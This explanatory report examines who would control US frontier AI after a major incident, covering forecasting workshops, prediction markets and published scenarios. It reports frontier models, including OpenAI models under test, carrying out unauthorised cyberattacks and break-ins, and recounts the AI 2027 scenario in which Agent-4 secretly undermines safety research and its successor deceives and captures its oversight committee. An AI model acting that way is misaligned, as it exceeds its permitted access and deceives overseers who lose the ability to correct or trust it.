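# Who takes control of frontier AI after a major AI incident: scenarios, forecasts and the factors that decide

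## The question, the terms and the possible holders of control

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and the companies that build them. In the United States, those companies are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which belongs to Elon Musk's SpaceX. Two years ago most people knew AI as a tool for looking things up and making images, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The frontier models of late 2026 solve long, complex problems on their own, and some have carried out cyberattacks that nobody authorised. If such a model caused a disaster, or someone used one to cause it, control of the models could pass to the president, the armed forces or intelligence agencies, one favoured company, or a wider group of regulators, courts, states and competitors.

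For now the companies make the main decisions themselves, partly because training a frontier model takes huge sums of money and a great many specialised chips, of which Nvidia is the leading maker. The other reason is that no federal statute requires an American company to ask permission before it trains or releases a model.

The companies' control is limited, though, because some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download, modify and run on their own machines. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites a September estimate by Mozilla that these models trail the best closed American ones by just over four months. On that estimate, a government that took over every leading American lab would have a lead of about four months, unless it could also slow the developers behind them.

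### Major incidents and warning shots

A major AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes or enables serious harm, or visibly comes close, and governments feel pressed to act as a result. A warning shot is an incident serious enough to alarm the public and officials but far short of an irrecoverable catastrophe. One example came in July 2026, when OpenAI models under test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

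The first definition depends partly on how governments react. If it counted only events that led to government action, action would follow every major incident by definition, and forecasting it would be pointless. The definition therefore requires only pressure to act, so it includes an incident after which officials felt pressure and held hearings but changed nothing.

Incidents also differ in cause. In a misuse attack, people use an AI system to do harm, while in a misalignment accident, the system causes harm by acting against its developer's intentions. Investigators may need weeks to determine which occurred, and politicians may act before they finish.

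### Control and ownership

Much of the public debate about governments and AI is about who should own it. Taimur Baig, chief economist of the Singaporean bank DBS, and the economist Anthony Annett argued in May 2026 for nationalising parts of the industry, and Khanna (2026), in *Who should own AI?*, answered that the state would do better as a referee than as the main player. But share ownership is a poor guide to control, as two proposals mentioned in Kim's *Why we need a TVA for AI* show. One would distribute AI profits to citizens through publicly held nonvoting shares, making the public a part-owner with no say. The other would give governments golden shares, which carry a veto when public safety is at risk and so give them far more control than the size of their stake would suggest.

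Control of frontier AI is the power to make four decisions, whoever owns the company:

- Train: whether a developer starts building a model, and at what scale.
- Release: whether anyone outside the developer gets the model, when, and in what form.
- Stop: whether to halt a training run or shut down a system already in operation.
- Use: who may put the model to work, and for which purposes.

Whoever has the final say on a decision holds it. A right to be told, or to give advice, falls short of that.

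A government could control all four decisions without owning a single share. For example, a licensing law could require a lab owned entirely by private investors to get an official's permit before starting a large training run, and a government testing agency's clearance before releasing each finished model to customers. The same official could order the lab to switch a system off within the hour. The licence could also list the permitted customers and purposes, with priority for the government's own work. The investors would still appoint the board, collect the profits and bear the losses, but they would no longer control any of the four decisions. Analysts use the term soft nationalization for the gradual growth of such control through contracts, licences, security rules and equity stakes.

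The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) used a similar test in *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, its report on a forecasting workshop. It called a project "USG-led" if the US government both decides whether to start and stop training and acquires the final model for its own purposes. This test covers training, stopping and part of use, but not ownership or release. A government that vetoed every public launch but let companies train what they liked would therefore not meet it, even though that government would hold one of the four decisions, perhaps the one the public would notice most.

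In practice, control is often partial. Under the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order that President Donald Trump signed on June 2, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, determines which models count as "covered frontier models", using a classified test of their ability to carry out cyber operations. Developers may then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The framework is voluntary, and the order expressly withholds any authority to create a mandatory licence or clearance, so the company keeps the release decision. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) nonetheless sees "significant institutional architecture" in the classified tests and the review window. That seems right, and it might matter after an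 incident because making an existing review compulsory is less work than creating one.

Use is already more evenly shared. In May 2026 eight AI companies agreed to deploy their systems on the classified networks of the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). The agreement made the department a large customer but gave it no say over the companies' other customers.

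Control can also be informal, which makes it hard to see from outside. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) describes a scenario in which a couple of officials visit each leading lab and ask unofficially to follow its progress, with existing laws on the export of military technology as an implicit threat. Nobody issues an order, but a lab that would not launch a model against the officials' wishes has given up part of the release decision. The essay's writer claims no expertise in law or government, and the scenario establishes only that such control is possible. A milder case occurred in November 2026, when Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to bring back Jensen Huang, the chief executive, who had resigned over a scandal. The board did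 so (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). The episode concerned the head of a chipmaker and not the release of an AI model, but it suggests how much influence informal pressure from the White House can have on a company.

### Four outcomes

In an executive takeover, the president and the White House gain control by order or pressure, without a new statute. The orders might rest on existing laws such as the Defense Production Act of 1950, which lets the president give government contracts priority and allocate materials and services for national defence. The main reason to take this outcome seriously is that a president can act faster than Congress, signing an order the same evening, before a hearing can be arranged.

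Military or intelligence control means that the defence department, the NSA or another intelligence body holds the power. The president commands these bodies too, so this outcome can look similar to executive takeover. The difference is who makes the working decisions. It is executive takeover if White House staff approve each release, and intelligence control if a classified office inside the NSA does so under the agency's own rules and with its own staff. Intelligence control may well continue after the president leaves office.

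A designated lab, or national champion, is one company that the government favours or requires others to support. The government could give it a monopoly on the most sensitive government work or first access to chips, or order rivals to hand over researchers and models. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) says the Trump administration is "not in the business of picking winners and losers", and the administration's agreements with eight companies at once are consistent with this. But the statement and the agreements both predate the July 2026 break-in, and a government in a crisis may care less about treating companies equally.

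Dispersal is the outcome in which more independent bodies hold a share of control after the incident than before. A court that can block a release counts as an independent body, as does a state attorney general or an outside auditor whose refusal binds the company. Three new offices that all answer to the president would not increase the count. Regulation can be very strict without dispersing control, for example if a single federal agency had power over all four decisions.

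Two proposals before Congress in late 2026 show how easy it is to overlook who would hold control. AP reports that some lawmakers want AI companies to preserve a "kill switch" so that they can stop their own systems after a breach. Lau and colleagues note that Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Both proposals are about stopping an AI system, but the first leaves the decision with the company and ensures that the company can carry it out, while the second moves the decision to the state.

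The outcomes can combine. One lab might do all the government's advanced work, with generals deciding what it trains and company engineers doing the training. That would be both a designated lab and military control. Mixed forms already exist on a small scale. Trump's June order is a presidential act that gives an intelligence agency a role. The director of national intelligence leads the Super Intelligence Force, the task force Trump set up in October, which reports to the president and his chief of staff, according to the Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. The probabilities of the four outcomes therefore need not add up to 100%. The total can be higher because the outcomes overlap, or well below 100% because the companies may keep control.

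### What a forecast is conditional on

Most published estimates give the overall probability that the government will take control of frontier AI, which is different from the probability that it will do so if a major incident happens.

Participants in the IAPS workshop gave, on average, a 34% median probability that a US government-led project will build and acquire the first AI system able to speed up AI research tenfold. The figure does carry a condition, namely that someone in the United States develops the first such system by 2035. The condition contains no incident. Write C for government control in this sense and I for a major incident beforehand. Then

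P(C) = P(C | I) × P(I) + P(C | no I) × (1 − P(I)),

where P(C | I), the conditional forecast, is the probability of control given that the incident has happened. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of an incident is 50%. The 34% is then the plain average of the two conditional figures. They might be 60% with an incident and 8% without one, in which case an incident changes nearly everything. They might equally be 34% and 34%, in which case it changes nothing. The published number cannot tell these cases apart.

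The same gap appears in *When (if ever) will a Manhattan/Apollo project toward AGI be launched?* (Anthony, 2020), a question on the forecasting site Metaculus. In October 2025 its 89 forecasters put the date at November 22, 2027, but that estimate covers a project started for any reason, not only one that follows an incident. Conditional forecasts are probably scarce because people disagree about what would count as a major incident, which makes it hard to write a test that settles the question, and because the question never gets an answer if no incident happens by the deadline.

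Even a good conditional forecast would not measure the effect of the incident itself. Disasters are more likely when AI is very capable, and governments then have strong reasons to step in anyway, so a high P(C | I) could come from the capability rather than the incident. An incident might even make a government-led project less likely if the model that failed was the government's own.

### From incident to holder of control

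Between a disaster and a new holder of control lie five steps, and the outcome can turn at each of them.

1. The incident. An AI system does harm or nearly does, and the government finds out. A company that hides the event breaks the chain at the start, which is one reason why the Super Intelligence Force warned companies in October against "delayed notification", as reported by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
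2. The finding of cause, or attribution. Someone decides, on technical or political grounds, who or what was responsible. Several bodies may compete to do so. A new cross-party AI caucus in the House of Representatives, for example, plans to assess the causes when AI systems malfunction and to inform Congress's response.
3. The choice of remedy. Officials prosecute, fine, require tests, impose licences, halt a model or build their own. The remedy has to fit the cause. Trump's June order tells the attorney general to give priority to prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers, which suits a misuse attack and does little about an accident in which no person meant any harm.
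4. The body that applies the remedy. At this step control acquires a holder. Take a rule that every frontier model must pass a test before release. If the test is classified, the NSA is the natural choice to run it. A civilian version could go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the body in the Commerce Department that tests AI models, or to private auditors. The rule is the same in each case and the power ends up in a different place.
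5. Whether the arrangement lasts. Courts can strike down an order, a later president can revoke it, and Congress can replace it or make it permanent. An executive takeover in the first week could turn into dispersal by the second year.

The steps do not always come in this order. Lawmakers and agencies often draft a remedy before anything goes wrong, then look for a finding of cause that supports it.

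In December 2026, the American companies still decide whether to train, release or stop their models, and they make most of the decisions about use. Six of them have signed a voluntary accord with Trump and agreed to hire external safety auditors by December 31, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force is conducting a 120-day review that began in mid-October without any new rules. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November and take over in January, but lawmakers have not agreed on a bill.

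## What forecasters have put numbers on

The most detailed numbers on government control come from the three-hour online workshop that Bill Anderson-Samways and Oscar Delaney of IAPS held in 2025. Six of the eleven participants were professional forecasters. The other five were experts on US AI policy who between them had worked at the Defense Department, the CIA, a national laboratory and two large AI companies.

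### How the IAPS workshop worked

The organisers used the IDEA protocol ("Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate"). Each participant first made a private forecast and wrote down reasons for it. Participants then saw one another's forecasts under pseudonyms, looked at data on past technologies, debated, and revised their forecasts if they wished. The organisers then averaged the answers. The protocol derives from the older Delphi method but does not push the group towards consensus, which would have given a false sense of precision on a question this uncertain.

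The workshop concerned AIR-10, IAPS's name for an AI that speeds up the work of a leading team of algorithm researchers tenfold. In principle, judges could test for this by blindly comparing the results of teams given ten weeks without any AI from after 2022 with those of teams given one week with the new system. Such a test may never happen, in which case a panel of experts would have to decide whether a system qualifies.

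A project counts as government-led only if the government both controls training and acquires the finished model. *The US Government’s Role In Advanced AI Development* gives two examples that don't qualify. In one, the president receives daily reports on a company's training run and could halt it, but the company keeps the model. In the other, a law requires companies to hand over a copy of any model with military uses, but the government has no say during training. Either would be a large transfer of control by today's standards, so the workshop's figures leave out much of what an incident might lead to.

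Participants gave a government-led project an average probability of 34%, with an average 90% interval of 11% to 61%. The forecasters averaged 28% and the policy experts 40%. Each participant's interval was the range in which they expected the answer of an ideal forecaster with all the available information to fall. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had been bolder, predicting some form of government project by 2027 or 2028. Metaculus forecasters were more sceptical, giving a 13% chance that a government project would produce the first "transformative AI".

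### Five forms of a government-led project

The participants also divided the 34% among five forms, which do not overlap:

| Form | What happens | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Consortium | The government coordinates two or more labs in one project | 14% |
| Private contractor | One company agrees to do the work | 9% |
| Government lab | One public lab does the work from start to finish | 4% |
| Nationalization | The project starts in a private lab and moves to a public one before it is complete | 4% |
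| Legal compulsion | The government forces one company to do the work | 3% |

The consortium came first mainly because four participants expected the government to avoid picking a winner and to want the expertise of several companies. One added that a consortium might need only coordination, whereas most of the alternatives would need Congress to approve enormous spending. Two participants pointed out that the category is also very broad, since it includes any project with two or more labs. Participants cited the rivalry between the companies and the administration's limited interest in large public-private projects as reasons against a consortium.

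The argument for a single contractor was that the company would have its own reasons to cooperate. A lab that already wants to build AIR-10 would get funding and perhaps some legal protection, and it might fear harsher measures later if it refused. But the government would still have to choose one company, and private contractors probably protect their systems less well than government labs do.

Four participants thought government labs were too far behind in computing power, and especially in talent, to develop AGI first. One suggested that the government could get around this by banning private AGI research and hiring the people who lose their jobs. This drastic step is one of the few routes on the list that would take the whole industry out of private hands.

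Participants explicitly cited a disaster as a reason for only one of the five forms, nationalization. One said that a sudden disaster could lead to it by making the government want to act quickly and decisively. Another replied that officials would probably know enough about progress inside the companies not to be taken by surprise. That reply is more convincing for surprising capabilities than for accidents, because officials who follow a lab's progress closely can still fail to foresee what its model will do. Other participants said that the public and lobbyists would oppose nationalization, that staff might resign in protest, and that the government would more likely act after a training run, once it had seen impressive results. A seizure at that point would not count as nationalization under the workshop's definition.

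Five participants named a military adversary with very advanced AI as a trigger for legal compulsion. One noted that the government had used Title I of the Defense Production Act, which covers priority orders, during the COVID-19 pandemic. The objections to compulsion were that companies are already trying to build AIR-10, so nobody needs to force them, and that employees could move to another company or abroad. The participants thought much more about losing a race to China than about an accident at home.

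### Military or civilian control

If a government-led project built AIR-10, participants put the chance that the Defense Department or an intelligence agency would mainly control it at 46%. Policy experts said 53% and forecasters 40%. Four participants argued that a security agency would be the natural choice because national security would be the main reason to start such a project, and three pointed to the defence budget, which has support from both parties. However, the Department of Energy has more high-performance computing, and a military project might exclude the many foreign researchers at the leading labs.

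Multiplying the two averages gives a rough overall probability of about 16% for a military or intelligence project (0.34 × 0.46) and about 18% for a civilian one (0.34 × 0.54). The estimate for a military project depends heavily on the panel. It is about 21% using the experts' numbers and 11% using the forecasters' numbers.

These categories only loosely match the four outcomes of an incident. The contractor and compulsion forms, which total 12%, come closest to a designated lab. The workshop gives no separate figure for executive takeover, because the civilian category (18%) would include both a project run directly by White House staff and one under the Department of Energy. It gives none for dispersal either, because a private lab would count as "not government-led" whether it had ten strong regulators or none.

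### Past technologies and fixed opinions

The organisers had collected 35 past American innovations in five reference classes, or sets of comparable cases, and calculated how often the government had led the project. The share was 78% for megaprojects (costing more than 0.1% of GDP), 63% for ambitious scientific and engineering projects, 57% for technologies with both beneficial and harmful uses, 40% for general-purpose technologies and 23% for earlier AI breakthroughs. Weighting the classes equally, their statistical tool gave 59% for AIR-10, with an interval of 21% to 88%.

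Eight of the eleven participants raised their overall estimate after seeing these data, but the group still ended far below 59%. Differences in the participants' initial estimates accounted for about 90% of the variation in their final ones (R² = 0.9). The average interval widened slightly, from 48.9 to 50.1 percentage points.

The gap is even wider for military control. The reference classes suggest that a military or intelligence body controls about 77% of government-led projects, a figure the organisers calculated only after the workshop. Based on these past cases, the chance of a military AI project would be near 45%, almost three times the 16% from the participants' answers. Taking the 45% at face value would be a mistake. One participant noted that the government has led fewer such projects since the Cold War, and today private companies pay for frontier AI themselves. The choice between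 16% and 45% depends on how much weight past cases deserve, which three hours of discussion did not settle.

### From 34% to a forecast after an incident

The 34% covers every path to a government-led project, including fear of China and a quiet decision to buy in early, but it still limits how high the probability after an incident can be. Write T for a government-led project that produces AIR-10 and I for a major incident beforehand. Projects that follow an incident are only some of all the projects, so P(T | I) × P(I) cannot be larger than P(T). Dividing both sides by P(I) gives

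P(T | I) ≤ P(T) / P(I).

If the chance of an incident were 50%, a figure chosen only for illustration, the ceiling on P(T | I) would be 34% / 50% = 68%. P(T | I) would reach that ceiling only if the government never started a project without an incident, which is an extreme assumption. If a project were instead half as likely without an incident as with one, and x were the probability with an incident, then 0.5x + 0.5 × 0.5x = 0.34. The probability of a project would then be about 45% with an incident and about 23% without one.

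In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), a survey from May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median superforecaster, a forecaster with an unusually good record, gave 70%, and the general public 35%. The experts and superforecasters thought that such an event, if it happens, has an even chance of happening by 2035, which implies a chance of about 31% by that year for the experts and 35% for the superforecasters.

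These figures do not exactly answer the workshop's question. AIR-10 might arrive well before 2035, which would leave less time for an incident to happen first. But if it arrives at all, progress will have been fast and accidents probably more common. The survey's threshold also excludes near misses, which can pressure governments too. The table below therefore treats the chance of an incident as an assumption and shows how much the answer depends on it.

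| Assumed chance of an incident | P(T given I) if a project is half as likely without an incident | P(T given I) if it is twice as likely without one | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 52% | 20% | none |
| 50% | 45% | 23% | 68% |
| 90% | 36% | 31% | 38% |

The bottom row applies if near misses count as incidents. With a definition that broad, an incident before AIR-10 is almost certain, so the forecast after an incident barely differs from the overall 34%. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 may already qualify. To measure the effect of a disaster, forecasters need a definition that excludes most of what happened in 2026.

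The ceiling is lower for the more coercive forms. If the chance of an incident is 50%, the workshop's 4% estimate for nationalization midway through a project implies a probability of at most 8% after an incident. The limit is 6% for legal compulsion and 31% for a military or intelligence project. Anyone who thinks a disaster would more likely than not lead to nationalization midway through a project must therefore believe either that the chance of a disaster is below 8% or that the workshop's 4% is too low. The second belief is easier to defend because the participants made their estimates before the incidents of 2026 and were thinking mainly about other triggers.

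### Prices and forecasts on public platforms

Four public platforms have hosted questions about government control of AI companies or government stakes in them. Metaculus collects forecasts without trading, Manifold uses play money, and Kalshi and Polymarket use real money. On a market, a contract that pays a dollar if the event happens and costs 40 cents implies a probability of about 40%.

The wording varies a good deal. Metaculus' *Will the US government take control of any US AI company* (2025) covers any American AI company or project. The Kalshi market requires "operational control" of a private one. Manifold's *Will the US government take control of OpenAI or its major technologies* defines control as direct managerial authority that is dominant but not necessarily complete. Manifold's *Will the US government functionally seize control of Anthropic by EOY2027?* comes closest to defining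 control as the power to make decisions, because it counts the power to override the board and executives on developing or deploying models. Manifold's *America Nationalizes Major AI org before 2029* accepts "ownership or control" of a major lab, which are different things. The Polymarket questions that the market tracker Orrery follows in *Will the US federal government take a stake in Anthropic PBC?* and *Will the US federal government take a stake in OpenAI?* are only about ownership.

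| Platform and question | Deadline | Probability | Date of value | Participation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus: control of any US AI company or project | Before 2029 | 20% | November 2025 | 82 forecasters |
| Kalshi, as tracked by Octagon AI: operational control of any private AI company or project | Before 2030 | 40% | June 2026 | 419 contracts |
| Manifold: control of OpenAI or its major technologies | Before 2030 | 21% | February 2026 | 88 traders |
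| Manifold: functional control of Anthropic | End of 2027 | 14% | April 2026 | 4 traders |
| Manifold: nationalization of a major AI lab | Before 2029 | 23% | September 2025 | 9 traders |
| Polymarket, as tracked by Orrery: federal stake in Anthropic | End of 2026 | 26% | May 2026 | $2,000 in open orders |
| Polymarket, as tracked by Orrery: federal stake in OpenAI | End of 2026 | 13% | May 2026 | $3,000 in open orders |

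All of these values date from before the July 2026 break-in, so none of them shows whether it changed anyone's mind.

The stake markets cover government ownership, which need not bring control. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* notes that in 2025 the government paid $8.9 billion for about 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel and received no board seat. Asked about similar deals with OpenAI and Anthropic, Trump said "I might". A purchase on those terms would settle a Polymarket question as a yes but leave all four decisions with the company.

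The stake prices were a poor guide even to whether the government would take a stake. In May traders put Anthropic's chance at twice OpenAI's. By early July the press had reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had discussed giving the government 5% of the company, while a source told Reuters that Anthropic and the White House had held no such talks, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (2026). The Anthropic price had also risen 8.5 points on a day when Orrery recorded no trades. The best offers to buy and sell were 28 cents apart, so a price of 26 cents is little more than a point somewhere between them.

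Kalshi's market has similar problems. PredictMarketCap's *Will the US government take control of any AI company or project* (2026) listed the price at 37% on March 18, 2026. In April the price fell nine points in one day and regained them two days later, and Octagon AI found no news to explain either move. By June, 419 contracts had traded, which would pay out $419 in total. Polymarket's *What will Anthropic's IPO valuation be?* was much busier, with $319,365 traded by early November.

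Thin markets stay wrong because traders earn too little by correcting them. A trader who believed in June that the true chance of a takeover was 20% could buy "No" contracts on Kalshi at 62 cents. The expected return is about 29%, but the money is tied up for three and a half years, so the annual return is 7% to 8% before fees and any interest, with a one-in-five chance of losing everything. Few well-informed people would make this trade, particularly when so few contracts are for sale.

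The gap between Kalshi and Metaculus also looks more like noise than judgment, probably because two small groups answered slightly different questions seven months apart. Taken literally, 20% before 2029 and 40% before 2030 would put half of the total risk in 2029 alone. The figures were even odder on Metaculus' *Will any of these AI companies be nationalized before Jan 1st 2030?* (2024), where only two people had made a forecast. They were 75% for "soft" and 40% for "hard" nationalization of at least one frontier company. Part of the difference is explained by how broad the soft version is. In Manifold's matching question, *Will any of the below AI companies be nationalized*, it would include government liaisons with broad oversight powers inside a company.

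The OpenAI market on Manifold has had more participants, and its price history is the most informative of the set. The price jumped 15 points on the day in June 2024 when Aschenbrenner published his essay predicting a government project. It stood at 37% that November, 30% in April 2025 and 21% in February 2026. Some of that fall is due to the approaching deadline, since with a constant monthly risk, the passage of time alone would have brought 37% down to about 30%. The rest suggests that traders became somewhat more sceptical about a takeover of OpenAI while its models improved a great deal.

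### Forecasts that carry a condition

In 2023 Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, held a two-day workshop called AI Pathways. About 20 forecasters and experts estimated how government policies and agreements between labs would change the state of AI in 2030. For example, they put the chance of more than ten developers at the front of the field at 51% or 68%, depending on policy towards AI hardware. Only five or six people answered each question on average, and the organisers warned that the forecasts had low to moderate resilience, so new information could easily shift them.

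The workshop dealt with incidents mainly through hypothetical scenarios. In one, terrorists use an AI model to blackmail politicians in several countries, media coverage drives governments to cooperate, and the United States leads them to a treaty limiting the size of training runs. The US government gains control over the chip supply, while the leading labs remain private. The organisers also defined a "moderate catastrophe" as a disaster that prompts a public statement of concern from a senior official of one of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council. Anyone could check whether that had happened, but a statement from a single foreign minister would be enough, so the definition is a poor measure of how much pressure a government is under.

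McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 24 experts and forecasters for *Conditional Trees*, a working paper from the Forecasting Research Institute, and turned their answers into 75 precise questions. They then had small groups estimate how likely some of the events in these questions were, and how much each would change the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100. One event was an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", in which by 2030 AI systems cut a large number of people off from, for example, their money, the vote or the internet. Eight superforecasters gave this a 16% chance. On average, they said it would make extinction about 13 times as likely, from a starting estimate of 0.25%. Experts who were already worried, with an average starting estimate near 17%, said it would nearly double the risk.

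The average multiplier of 13 should be read with care because, as in the IAPS example, an event's probability limits its multiplier. An event with a 16% chance cannot multiply the probability of anything else by more than 1/0.16, or about six. For the average to reach 13, at least one forecaster must have thought the event much less likely than 16%, and McCaslin and colleagues say that a single strong opinion raised this question's score. The average multiplier was 23 for a different event, in which AI unintentionally kills more than a million people and experts judge that the world's response did not noticeably reduce the danger. Because that question combines the disaster with the ineffective response, we can't tell which worried the forecasters more.

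These numbers measure the risk of extinction and don't cover who would run the labs after a warning shot. Forecasters could use the same method for that question. They could estimate the chance of a precisely defined incident, then the chance that the government gains the power to override a lab's board within two years, both if the incident happens and if it does not.

Experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey also gave conditional forecasts, but for different rates of AI progress. The median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050 at 1% if progress to 2030 is slow and 5% if it is rapid. Forecasts of what follows an incident could also hold the rate of progress fixed, which would help separate the effect of the disaster from that of more capable AI.

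One of the survey's questions concerned the power to decide on release. Experts and superforecasters gave a 50% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On June 12, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that the order did not count because both models had already been released.

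## Written scenarios and crisis exercises

The forecasters at the IAPS workshop estimated the probability of nationalization but gave only a few sentences on how it might happen. Scenario writers pick a trigger, follow events month by month and end with someone in control, usually without giving a probability. Organisers of crisis exercises also pick the trigger, but they let players make the decisions and can rerun the same crisis with different people.

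A good scenario can show that each event could cause the next, and which decisions the ending depends on, but it can't show that the whole sequence is likely. If a scenario has five turning points, each with a 70% chance given the ones before it, the probability of the whole sequence is 0.7⁵, or about 17%. Adding detail often makes a scenario more convincing, but can't make it more probable. It therefore matters which steps the writers argue for and which they only assert.

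### From a Manhattan Project to soft nationalization

Several later writers borrowed from or argued against Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* (June 2024). Aschenbrenner expected rapid progress to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, and thought its importance for national security would force the US government to act. He expected it to organise a "Manhattan Project for AI", like the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb, and bring existing frontier research into it. He also allowed for looser arrangements, such as defence contracts or voluntary agreements, that would leave the companies privately owned.

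In Aschenbrenner's scenario, the government consolidates AI research because the technology is valuable, so the scenario doesn't require a disaster. Its weakest step is the assumption that the technology's importance leads to consolidation, because a government can secure a technology it considers vital without running the research itself. Aschenbrenner dates the consolidation to 2027 or 2028, but by December 2026 the government had not begun to merge the labs' work into one project.

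The analysts who coined the term "soft nationalization" made a similar objection in 2024. They expected the US government to tighten its control gradually, choosing from thirteen sets of measures that range from monitoring a lab's daily work, to limiting its customers and training runs, to buying its shares. They gave three reasons against an outright seizure. Several leading labs belong to companies worth more than a trillion dollars each, those companies have built their long-term plans around the labs' models, and a takeover would meet strong legal and political resistance.

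Critics replied that these obstacles would matter little to a government that was frightened enough. The analysts answered that such a government would still want control more than ownership, and that officials might take three to five years to become as worried as AI researchers. A major incident matters to this disagreement because it could frighten officials within days.

The analysts illustrated their model with three invented cases:

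- In 2027 China and Saudi Arabia lure away hundreds of top American researchers with huge salaries, and the government takes a low level of control.
- In 2029 intelligence agencies learn that China has made a breakthrough in autonomous drone swarms. The government ties the labs more closely to the defence industry, a medium level of control.
- In 2035 a biotech startup finds that its AI can design viruses to target particular people or ethnic groups. The government buys the whole company and outlaws similar private research.

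The response is strongest in the third case, although nobody has yet been hurt. That case involves a startup, which a government can buy far more easily than it can buy Google. It suggests that fear of a specific danger can lead to full government ownership, but it doesn't show that the same would happen to a frontier lab.

### The theft and the memo in AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that leads the American AI race. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote the story by repeatedly asking what would happen next, and they scrapped and restarted it many times. They then added a second, more hopeful ending from roughly the same premises.

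The first of the story's two incidents is a theft. In February 2027 OpenBrain shows officials a model that is nearly as good at hacking as the best humans. A staff memo gives the president options up to full nationalisation, but his advisers from the tech industry talk him out of it, and he only adds security requirements to OpenBrain's defence contract. Chinese agents then steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In response, the White House puts military and intelligence personnel on OpenBrain's security team and authorises cyberattacks on China's leading lab. By May anyone working on the models needs a security clearance. The government now has a say over who works at OpenBrain, but the company still decides what to train and release.

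In August the White House draws up a plan in case China catches up. The government would use the Defense Production Act to take the data centres of trailing American companies and give them to OpenBrain, raising OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. American companies together hold 70%, so OpenBrain's American rivals would lose about three-fifths of their computing power. The plan would make OpenBrain a designated lab in the fullest sense. Kokotajlo and colleagues concede that doing this against the will of the rivals' chief executives would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) lends the idea some support. It suggests that the act might allow a de facto ban on frontier training outside a government project, since the president could control the supply of computing power.

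The second incident is a failure by the developer. In September OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest model, Agent-4, is secretly undermining safety research, and a whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and many legislators want to stop AI development. The White House instead expands its defence contract with OpenBrain to set up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and several government employees. It considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs down when employees protest.

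The committee then votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 inside the company. Here the government does share one of the four decisions, whether to stop a system. Agent-4 then builds a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 and feeds the committee reassuring evidence. By December Agent-5 is advising powerful members of Congress, the cabinet and the military, and the committee's control is largely a formality. In the other ending, OpenBrain discovers that Agent-4 is misaligned and shuts it down, according to *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up by the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind the original scenario.

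The ending depends heavily on that vote, which two committee members could have reversed by changing sides. But the story omits how the government's members voted and how many of the ten votes they had. The committee would be close to an executive takeover if they were in the majority, but otherwise it would be a company-controlled board with some officials on it.

The scenario's technical steps have more support than its political ones. Kokotajlo and colleagues published separate forecasts of computing power, security, timelines, the speed of progress and the goals AI systems might develop. A reader can check, for example, why security good enough to stop criminals would not stop a foreign intelligence service. The political steps rest mostly on footnotes. In one, the writers argue that Congress and the courts couldn't stop OpenBrain because these institutions are too slow, divided, poorly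 informed or deferential to the president. That short assertion largely determines who can end up in control. The writers also say they have little confidence in the type of defence contract they chose, and that they picked it to make the story concrete.

The premise of a single dominant company has also become less plausible. The AI Futures Project observed that several companies were competing for the lead at the start of 2026, and its follow-up gives OpenBrain two rivals only one month behind. Officials who want to back one lab would then have no obvious choice, and giving that lab the others' data centres would be harder to justify.

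Manuel, who introduced the scenario on the Effective Altruism Forum, says it drew on wargames, trend extrapolation and expert feedback. The scenario is a single narrative, so readers cannot tell from it how often players in the wargames reached the same outcome.

### Four scenarios from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, California, believes that AI development on its present course will probably end in catastrophe. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), its technical governance team describes four ways the world might respond to advanced AI and gives each a rough rating on four dangers. One of these is "lock-in", in which harmful values or conditions, such as a global dictatorship, become permanent.

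| Scenario | Who holds control | Loss of control of AI | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | States acting together | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US National Project | The US government | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | Private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Threat of Sabotage | Each major state can stop its rivals | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

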